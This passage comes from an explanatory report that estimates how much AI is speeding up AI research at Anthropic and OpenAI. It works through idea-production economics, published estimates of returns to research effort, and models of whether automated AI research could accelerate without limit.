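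But wordier code probably does not explain the most recent growth. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code by the start of this period, and Kwa has heard that newer models do not write much wordier code than older ones. A bigger worry is that researchers are producing code that adds little to their research, perhaps because AI has made coding more fun.

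Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone have multiplied output per researcher at Anthropic by about 2.5. The estimate would be higher if AI also helps with other work. For example, a 1.3-times speed-up on everything except coding would raise his simplest estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. He presents all this as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

### How much of the work AI does

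In September 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Anthropic calls this prototype measure the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the company examined internal records of its work, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

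Work at AL4 rose from under 1% of the total in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. At AL5, Claude would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). If the evaluating model rated Claude's work too highly, the index would be inflated. The cut-off at AL4 could also make the change look more sudden than it was. If much of the work was just short of that level in February, a fairly small improvement in Claude could have raised a lot of it to AL4.

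The index measures the share of work done by Claude, not how fast the work goes. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the 26% figure "the clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. If the 26% refers to staff time before AI, and Claude saves all of that time and none anywhere else, output per researcher would rise to about 1.35 times its previous level (1/0.74). The true number could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, since people still have to supervise it.

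OpenAI reports mainly how much its researchers use AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

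Much of the growth came suddenly. OpenAI's chart shows that median spending stayed at around $150 a day into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) guesses that staff gained access around then to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a single model changed researchers' habits within weeks, which would support the premise that AI developers adopt their own systems quickly. But spending doesn't measure results, since an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts for as much as one that solves the problem.

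OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. Agents succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these figures.

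In its July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote this as a sign that AI labour has become a fast-growing input to research. Since no share can exceed 100%, the share must have started at 1% or less. It could have grown from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%, and these would mean very different things for OpenAI's research. Cunningham and colleagues think that companies probably still spend much less on running AI for internal coding than on staff or experiments.

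### Estimates of the progress multiplier

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also said that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. The gains came more from carrying out engineering work than from research judgement. Anthropic has not published the method behind its claim about pace, so outsiders cannot check it.

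The conversion from the start of this section shows how the claim and the fourfold median gain in a staff poll could both be true, though they seem to conflict. The table below applies the conversion to three estimates of output per researcher at Anthropic, with software again accounting for 46% of progress.

| Output per researcher | Research-effort multiplier (labour's power 1/3) | Progress multiplier | Research-effort multiplier (labour's power 0.55) | Progress multiplier |
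|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research) | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll) | 1.59 | 1.27 | 2.14 | 1.53 |

Even the fourfold estimate implies that the pace of progress rises by only about half. Doubling the pace would require output per researcher to rise about eightfold with the higher exponent on labour, and about 32-fold with the lower one.

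Kwa leaves out the third step and compares the research-effort multiplier directly with Anthropic's threshold. On that reading, a doubling requires output per researcher to rise about 3.5 times. The staff poll would then put Anthropic above the threshold, so either the staff overestimated their gains or labour matters less than Greenblatt suggests. Kwa's own estimate, based on lines of code, is below the threshold with or without the third step.

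So a company could truthfully report no doubling even after AI had transformed its researchers' work. Kwa thinks Anthropic would need to automate more than 90% of its coding to reach his 3.5. The claim is also several months old. Anthropic's code output per person and the share of work that Claude leads have risen a good deal since the spring, and the progress multiplier may have risen too.

AI progress can be fast even when the progress multiplier is low. Kwa imagines a company whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while its output per researcher grows 3.5-fold. Its research would go about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling and the extra computing power for the rest. An outsider who saw only the fivefold speedup might credit all of it to AI.

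The figures that companies publish do not show how much of the acceleration is due to AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that the leading developers each report different statistics, and that it is unclear whether these are the ones that matter most for forecasting. Toner and colleagues add that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, so a company can choose what to reveal and when. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that research productivity rises about 9% with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the 15% that a self-sustaining acceleration would need. For now, they have to base this estimate on the gains that engineers report.

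To improve surveys, METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more accurately than the staff doing the work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. The answers would help show how much of a gain in researchers' output turns into research progress, which is one of the most uncertain steps in the conversion.

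## Returns to research effort when AI does the research

People still do part of the research today, but whether gains compound is easier to see in a simpler case where AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Better software is then the only source of progress. Each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work.

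Eth and Davidson illustrate this with invented numbers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers will need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers will need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time the workforce doubles. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up. The first doubling still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half and the third just over one, and any number of doublings takes less than eight months in total. Progress would keep a steady pace if the work doubled each time the workforce did.

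### Jones's equation

Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers try the same ideas or wait for each other's results.

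The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the research staff stays the same size, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time A doubles.

Jones designed the equation for a whole economy. As Ord explains, Jones suggested that technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers, who kept technology growing even though ideas got harder to find.

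*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that they are. In fields including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken many more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. In its data for the whole US economy, research effort grew by about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014, or nearly thirtyfold in total, while productivity grew by only 1.4% a year.

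These figures are less certain than they look. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the US data and could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. Research probably matters, but this measure, spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of college-educated men, is crude. Effort and productivity also rose together so smoothly that 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart.

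Progress can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, as long as they get harder slowly enough. Bloom and colleagues found that progress needs ever more researchers in fields including computer hardware. Yet Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. They warn that this estimate may be somewhat too high.

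### The condition for acceleration

When AI does all the research, R is the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = constant × A^λ × A^(1−β) = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives a growth rate equal to a constant times A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if r = λ/β is above one, falls if r is below one, and stays the same if r is exactly one. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

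Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, not for the ratio λ/β. The two are always on the same side of one, but they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, his r is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2.

He also notes that this equation describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was the better option.

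Whether doublings speed up or slow down depends on r. If β is 0.5, a λ of 0.6 gives an r of 1.2, and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. A λ of 0.4 gives an r of 0.8, and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.93 months | 1.07 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 0.5 months | 2 months |
| First 5 doublings together | 4.4 months | 5.8 months |
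| First 10 doublings together | 7.5 months | 13.9 months |
| First 20 doublings together | 11.2 months | 41.8 months |
| All doublings together | 15 months | No limit |

When r is 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 15 times the first one, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely efficient within 15 months, but in practice something would stop it first.

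The two cases are hard to tell apart at the start. Software is 32 times as efficient after five doublings in both, and the accelerating case gets there only about six weeks sooner. A forecaster whose measurements of efficiency were off by 10% or 15% could easily misjudge which case applied. After a year the difference would be obvious, because efficiency would have doubled about 23 times in the accelerating case (a factor of eight million) and nearly nine times in the other (a factor of about 500).

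The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and r and λ together determine how quickly. If r is 1.2 and there is no duplication (λ = 1), each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about nine months instead of 15.

### Estimating r from past research

AI does not yet do all of its own research, so forecasters estimate r from the record of human researchers. Suppose that efficiency has grown at a steady rate for years. The growth rate in Jones's equation is δ R^λ A^(−β), so for this to stay constant, research effort must have grown just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. That means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, or

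r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

This gives r without requiring separate values for λ and β. It also fits the description of r as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once, because cumulative effort and yearly effort grow at the same rate when growth is steady.

Researchers' estimates of growth at AI laboratories are wide enough that r could be 1 or 3.3. It would be 1 if staff and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year, and 3.3 if staff only doubled while efficiency grew tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings.

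This shortcut works best when both growth rates have been steady for a long time. For example, a team of fixed size in a new field will still make improvements while the easy ones last. Its research effort has not grown, so dividing the growth rates would give an infinite r, even if the true value were very low.

Something like this happens with computer chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and measured research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran on proposed changes. Tests grew by 23% a year and the program's efficiency by 55% a year. The shortcut of dividing the second rate by the first would make r about 2.4, well above the threshold of one. When they used the more careful method and fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength, r came out at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below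 the threshold, though the margin of error includes one.

Even the careful method cannot establish how much progress extra effort caused. If contributors ran more tests when they saw good opportunities for improvement, some of the progress that seems to come from extra effort was due to the opportunities. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

### The published estimates

Other fields have much less data than chess. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only the average growth in efficiency over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. They started with a range for r of about 0.03 to 37.5 and used Bayesian statistics to update it with the data. The resulting ranges are much narrower, but each rests on a single observation of efficiency growth.

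Two of the four fields are branches of AI. The central estimate is 1.4 for computer vision, which covers tasks such as recognising what is in a photograph, and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The other two fields are older kinds of software, one for solving logic puzzles and the other for finding the best plan under a set of constraints.

Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for returns to research effort range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three branches of AI research. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency alone, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

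Eth and Davidson adjust the computer vision figure by judgement. They first raise it to a best guess of between 1 and 4, because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run and because better software also makes models more capable. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more chips for their experiments.

Davidson and Houlden go through similar adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

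1. They start at 1.4, the figure for computer vision.
2. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models, which they judge to be worth more than extra copies of the old ones.
3. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts.
4. They lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer grow.
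5. They lower it to 1.7 because bigger computers used to open up new kinds of algorithm to discover, which would no longer happen.
6. They lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030, as software gets closer to its limits.

Davidson and Houlden's final estimate of r is close to their starting figure only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Without the doubling for capability, the other adjustments would give an r of about 0.6. That doubling is based partly on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and partly on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. They give a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6.

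| Source | What it covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Planning under constraints | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
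| Ho and Whitfill | Three branches of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | Extends below one in two of the three |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, fixed chips | None given | About 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, fixed chips | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

These eight pieces of evidence are not all independent. Both estimates for AI software on fixed chips start from the computer vision figure, so an error in that figure would affect them too.

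For the whole US economy, r is only about 0.3, based on data from Bloom and colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses values of λ and β that give almost the same ratio, yet calculates that a decade of rapid growth in AI research effort could bring more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress. The calculation assumes the growth in effort, so technology does not have to generate it by itself.

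### Why the estimates fall on both sides of one

Most of the estimates of r are close enough to one that modest errors in measuring effort or efficiency could move them across that threshold. Effort is harder to measure than efficiency. Counting authors gives a student's first paper the same weight as an experienced researcher's best work. If newcomers to a growing field are on average less productive than the people already there, real effort has grown more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

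Researchers also have to decide whom to count when they measure effort in a field. Erdil and colleagues note that a count for computer chess could include only the people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, a narrow count usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing, which lowers the estimate of r.

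Ideas also spill over from one field to another. Today's language models use residual connections, shortcuts between a neural network's layers that became popular through work on computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who developed these shortcuts. If the outside work grew more slowly than the field itself, the count overstates the growth in total effort and makes the estimate of r too low, while faster outside growth makes it too high.

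The choice of efficiency measure can matter just as much. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every nine months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months using a fixed level of performance. Dividing the growth rates gives an r for computer vision of about 1.45 with Epoch AI's figure and about 0.8 with OpenAI's. Most of the gap comes from measuring different things, though the two studies also cover somewhat different years.

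Both figures also concern the efficiency of training a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the efficiency of running one. Davidson and Houlden estimate that making training four times as efficient makes running a model between two and four times as efficient. At the low end of that range, r would be half as large.

Even with better data, the equation itself might not apply. Jones designed it for an economy in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds for a workforce that doubles every month. It sets no limit on how much researchers can achieve by working in parallel. With λ at 0.6, it implies that a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, even if each experiment still took a week to run.

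### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden use their estimate of r to simulate what would happen after AI took over all the research at a leading company. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as that person but thinks 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, while the supply of chips stays fixed. Three quantities largely determine the results.

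The first is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once AI systems start doing the research. Davidson and Houlden assume a factor between two and 32, with a median of eight. Part of their evidence is a survey in which five AI researchers gave estimates between two and 20 for AI progress as a whole, with an average of about five. That average implies a tenfold speed-up in software if software accounts for half of all progress. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below both estimates to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems might already have found the easiest improvements.

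The next parameter is r, which has a median of 1.2. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero at a ceiling where no further improvement is possible. Starting from 1.2, r drops below one and progress begins to slow after only a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling.

The last is the distance to that ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden put at six to 16 factors of ten. They estimate that a person learning from birth to adulthood uses about a ten-thousandth of the computation they expect it will take to train the first such AI. Matching human learning would therefore be a gain of about four factors of ten, give or take two. They add another four to ten because people see little data over a lifetime, much of it irrelevant to AI research, and because brains face physical limits that software does not. They acknowledge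 that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. Even the low end of their range, a millionfold gain, is far larger than the 700-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026.

A fourth, less important quantity sets how fast the pace changes, allowing for duplicated work and the need for experiments. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values for all four quantities. They measured the results in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting gains from both software and chips. All progress in the simulation comes from software, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

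They found about a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in ten. But these probabilities depend mostly on the assumed initial speed-up. If software kept improving at its new pace, with no acceleration, slowdown or ceiling, three years of progress in one year would need a speed-up of at least a factor of six, and ten years would need at least a factor of 20. The table shows how often the assumed range of initial speed-ups would include values that large, next to the results of the full simulation.

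| Progress | Full simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop makes almost no difference to the probabilities, because the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down. It matters much more over four months, when the fastest runs have a short burst of extremely rapid progress. The 60% figure is therefore mainly evidence about how much a huge new workforce would speed up research, and only weak evidence about whether the gains would compound. The simulation cannot settle that question either, because the share of runs in which progress accelerates at first, also about 60%, reflects the range Davidson and Houlden chose for r, in which about 60% of the values are above one.

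In one variation, developers had to train each new model from scratch and used some of the software gains to shorten the training runs. This hardly changed the results. In another, AI took over research gradually over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, but this variation also started with a higher r and a more distant ceiling, so gradual automation may not have caused the increase.

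Erdil, who helped produce the estimates for chess and computer vision, is more sceptical. In work with Barnett that Davidson and Houlden cite, he doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect it to last for at least several factors of ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers, but they think AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, and might be more than ten times.

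## Feedback when only part of the research is automated

While people still do some of the research, the strength of the loop also depends on the tasks that AI cannot do.

Most research tasks are complements, which means that a lot of one is worth little without enough of the others. An experiment needs an idea, working code, and someone to judge whether the result will hold up in a larger model. If AI writes the code a hundred times faster and nothing else changes, researchers soon have more code than ideas to test. The slow tasks then take up nearly all of their time and limit how fast the project can move. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

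How much the slow tasks hold back the rest depends on whether more work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. For example, a company short of good judgement about which experiments to run could run many cheap ones instead. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when tasks must stay in fixed proportions and rises as tasks become easier to swap. Tasks are complements when it is below one. If AI does half of the research instantly, output only doubles when the elasticity is zero, as in the example of the researcher's eight-hour day. It rises about sixfold when the elasticity is 0.61, a value Epoch AI uses in its model of AI automation. In both cases, output then stops rising until AI learns to do more of the tasks.

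According to Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The first two change as AI improves, so a forecaster needs to know how fast they would have to grow for progress to keep accelerating.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

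Tadepalli worked this out in October 2026 for a company with a fixed number of researchers and chips. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the research output AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models. He assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task, so a model that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient.

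He doesn't think they are interchangeable across research as a whole. Jones's equation, in its usual form, adds up all research labour as if it were the same. It therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, no number of weak AI researchers can do a task that is too hard for each of them individually.

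The table applies his formula with an elasticity of 0.61. It shows how many times more research the company does than its staff could do alone.

| AI labour, compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 | 100 |
| 1,000 times as much | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |

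If AI can do only half of the tasks, making AI more efficient soon stops helping much. Going from 100 to 1,000 times as much AI labour adds only about 6% to total research, because people still have to do the other half.

Raising capability alone also fails, but because the chips can still run only a fixed amount of AI labour. If that amount equals the labour of the company's existing staff, total research can at most double, even if AI can do 99% of the tasks. When AI learns new tasks, the same amount of labour is spread across more of them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. Without efficiency gains, the research workforce stays the same size, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

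A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both efficiency and capability to grow fast enough. For efficiency, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the amount of AI labour that the chips supply, which is the same test as for r under full automation. For capability, each doubling of research effort must more than double the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research, which is the level the company would reach with unlimited AI labour. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

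In this model, some research tasks always remain for people, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks quickly enough. The model is useful for forecasting because researchers can try to measure the speed of automation now.

### How fast capability and efficiency are growing

Tadepalli estimates each return from past growth rates. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. Even if that figure is right, growth would accelerate only slowly at first. Each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5%.

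Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and looks at how working hours divide between short and long tasks in METR's test suite. If real research has the same mix, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

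The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. On these figures, each doubling of research effort cuts the share of research that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. The return to capability is 3.45, which looks well above one.

The return may be lower than this estimate. The 60% figure comes from the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took people more than four hours and at most 18.5. When Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, the figure falls to about 30%, which would reduce the return to about 1.4. Even with the 60% figure, the return would be about 1.4 if research tasks could not substitute for each other at all. With both the 30% figure and no substitution, it would be about 0.5, and the tasks only humans can do would stop the acceleration. METR also says that its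 tasks, unlike real work, are scored automatically and have a clearly defined scope, so the time horizon may overstate how much research AI can take over.

The efficiency estimate combines four sources, whose estimates range from about 9% a year to more than threefold. Half of the weight goes to the source most relevant to the model, which measures the fall in the cost of running open models at a fixed test score. But that source covers few models and a short period. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help models of every size equally. Leaving it out and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the return to efficiency from 1.07 to about 1.26.

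Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published estimates, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He thinks the data are too noisy, and too much about the past, to support a precise probability. In the median simulation the lower of the two returns is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold, so about half the draws fall on each side however wide the ranges are.

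The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements would help most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress explodes, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. Progress explodes in almost none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations, so a company that reports how many tasks AI can do may be leaving out the more important number, how quickly the cost of doing them is falling.

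The model leaves out experimental compute, one of the most likely bottlenecks, which makes an explosion look more likely than it is. It also counts AI becoming much better than people at choosing research directions only as greater efficiency on a single task, so it understates how much superhuman judgement could raise the chance of an explosion.

### How strong the loop is now

Tadepalli's conditions describe where the loop ends up once AI does most of the work. A loop could satisfy them and still be too weak to sustain itself today. Cunningham and colleagues estimated its present strength in September 2026 by multiplying three numbers:

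1. The return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
2. The proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the ECI, which nobody has measured well.
3. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5. When algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, models gain 6.5 points.

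The loop sustains itself if the product is above one. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Gaining a point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort if the return is 1. If the new point raises effort by that much, the next point can arrive just as soon with the same staff and chips. Anthropic would have met this condition if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

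Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any speed-up from AI. They spread the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's staff poll evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, and Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of four is about 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort would have had to rise by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or about 12, over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

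This calculation overstates the feedback loop's strength, because the staff were describing their own output, not total research effort. A fourfold gain in their output corresponds to a research-effort multiplier of only about 1.6, or 2.1 if labour matters more, which is about 3% or 5% per ECI point. These figures would be lower if the staff overestimated their gains, as Cunningham and colleagues think very likely.

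The poll was also about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. This mismatch would change the conclusion only if both Mythos Preview scored no more than nine points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the fourfold gain were a gain in research effort.

The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% figure would then exceed the threshold, but the 3% and 5% figures would not.

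Spending on AI labour could instead raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth of staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They don't know the shares, so their calibration leaves out inference compute. If inference compute had made up 5% of spending and grown 100-fold in a year, research effort would have grown about 3.6-fold instead of threefold, and the threshold would rise to about 18%.

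The spending shares offer another way to estimate the gain from each ECI point. Research from 2023 on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI labour. If companies divide their budgets well, the share spent on running AI shows how much extra AI labour adds to research. At a share of 10%, each ECI point would add between 1.5% and 3% to research effort, in line with the lower figure from the staff poll. Even if a point is worth 30% more labour, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI before a point added 15% to research effort. However, today's agents may gain much more from extra capability than the models of 2023 did.

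The most serious weakness of the 9% figure is that it is an average. In a made-up example where research effort doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the gain per point is rising, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Better research judgement may matter more than faster coding, because judgement is one of the bottlenecks on the rest of the work.

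The calibration is therefore reasonable evidence that the feedback loop was too weak between early 2025 and mid-2026, but poor evidence about the months since. Two of the researchers who did the calibration say in a METR research note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, periods of rapid progress that end when AI runs out of things it can improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the computing power needed from 100 units to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5 units, a further efficiency gain of 9%. Progress then stalls unless AI learns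 to improve the other process.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm gets close to its natural limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have far to go.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as reducing the cost of running finished models or improving their performance with better prompts and tools. They expect it to help less with designing new architectures, because testing a change may require training a large model.

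*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a related limit, treating possible improvements as apples on a tree. An AI agent is like a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and a robot can reach 30 of them. A person working alone picks a tenth of the remaining apples each week, so picking 30 takes about three and a half weeks. If the robot picks its 30 first, it saves the person that time, but the person still picks a tenth of what remains each week afterward. A second robot with the same reach would save no more time, because the apples it could reach are already gone.

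Most models of AI research assume that AI makes people more productive or that it can replace them. Under either assumption, better AI permanently speeds up progress. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI instead brings a single jump, and progress then returns to its old pace. The jumps might be hard to see in practice, since companies release new models every few months and each human discovery can create new work for agents.

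The jumps can still build into a self-sustaining acceleration. If the robot grows taller by eating the apples, each generation reaches a new band of the tree, and what it finds there determines how much taller the next one grows. For that to happen, each doubling of METR's time horizon must lead to enough new improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether it does depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the reach of current AI, which nobody knows in advance. A forecaster who saw one large jump could not tell from it whether the next would be larger or smaller.

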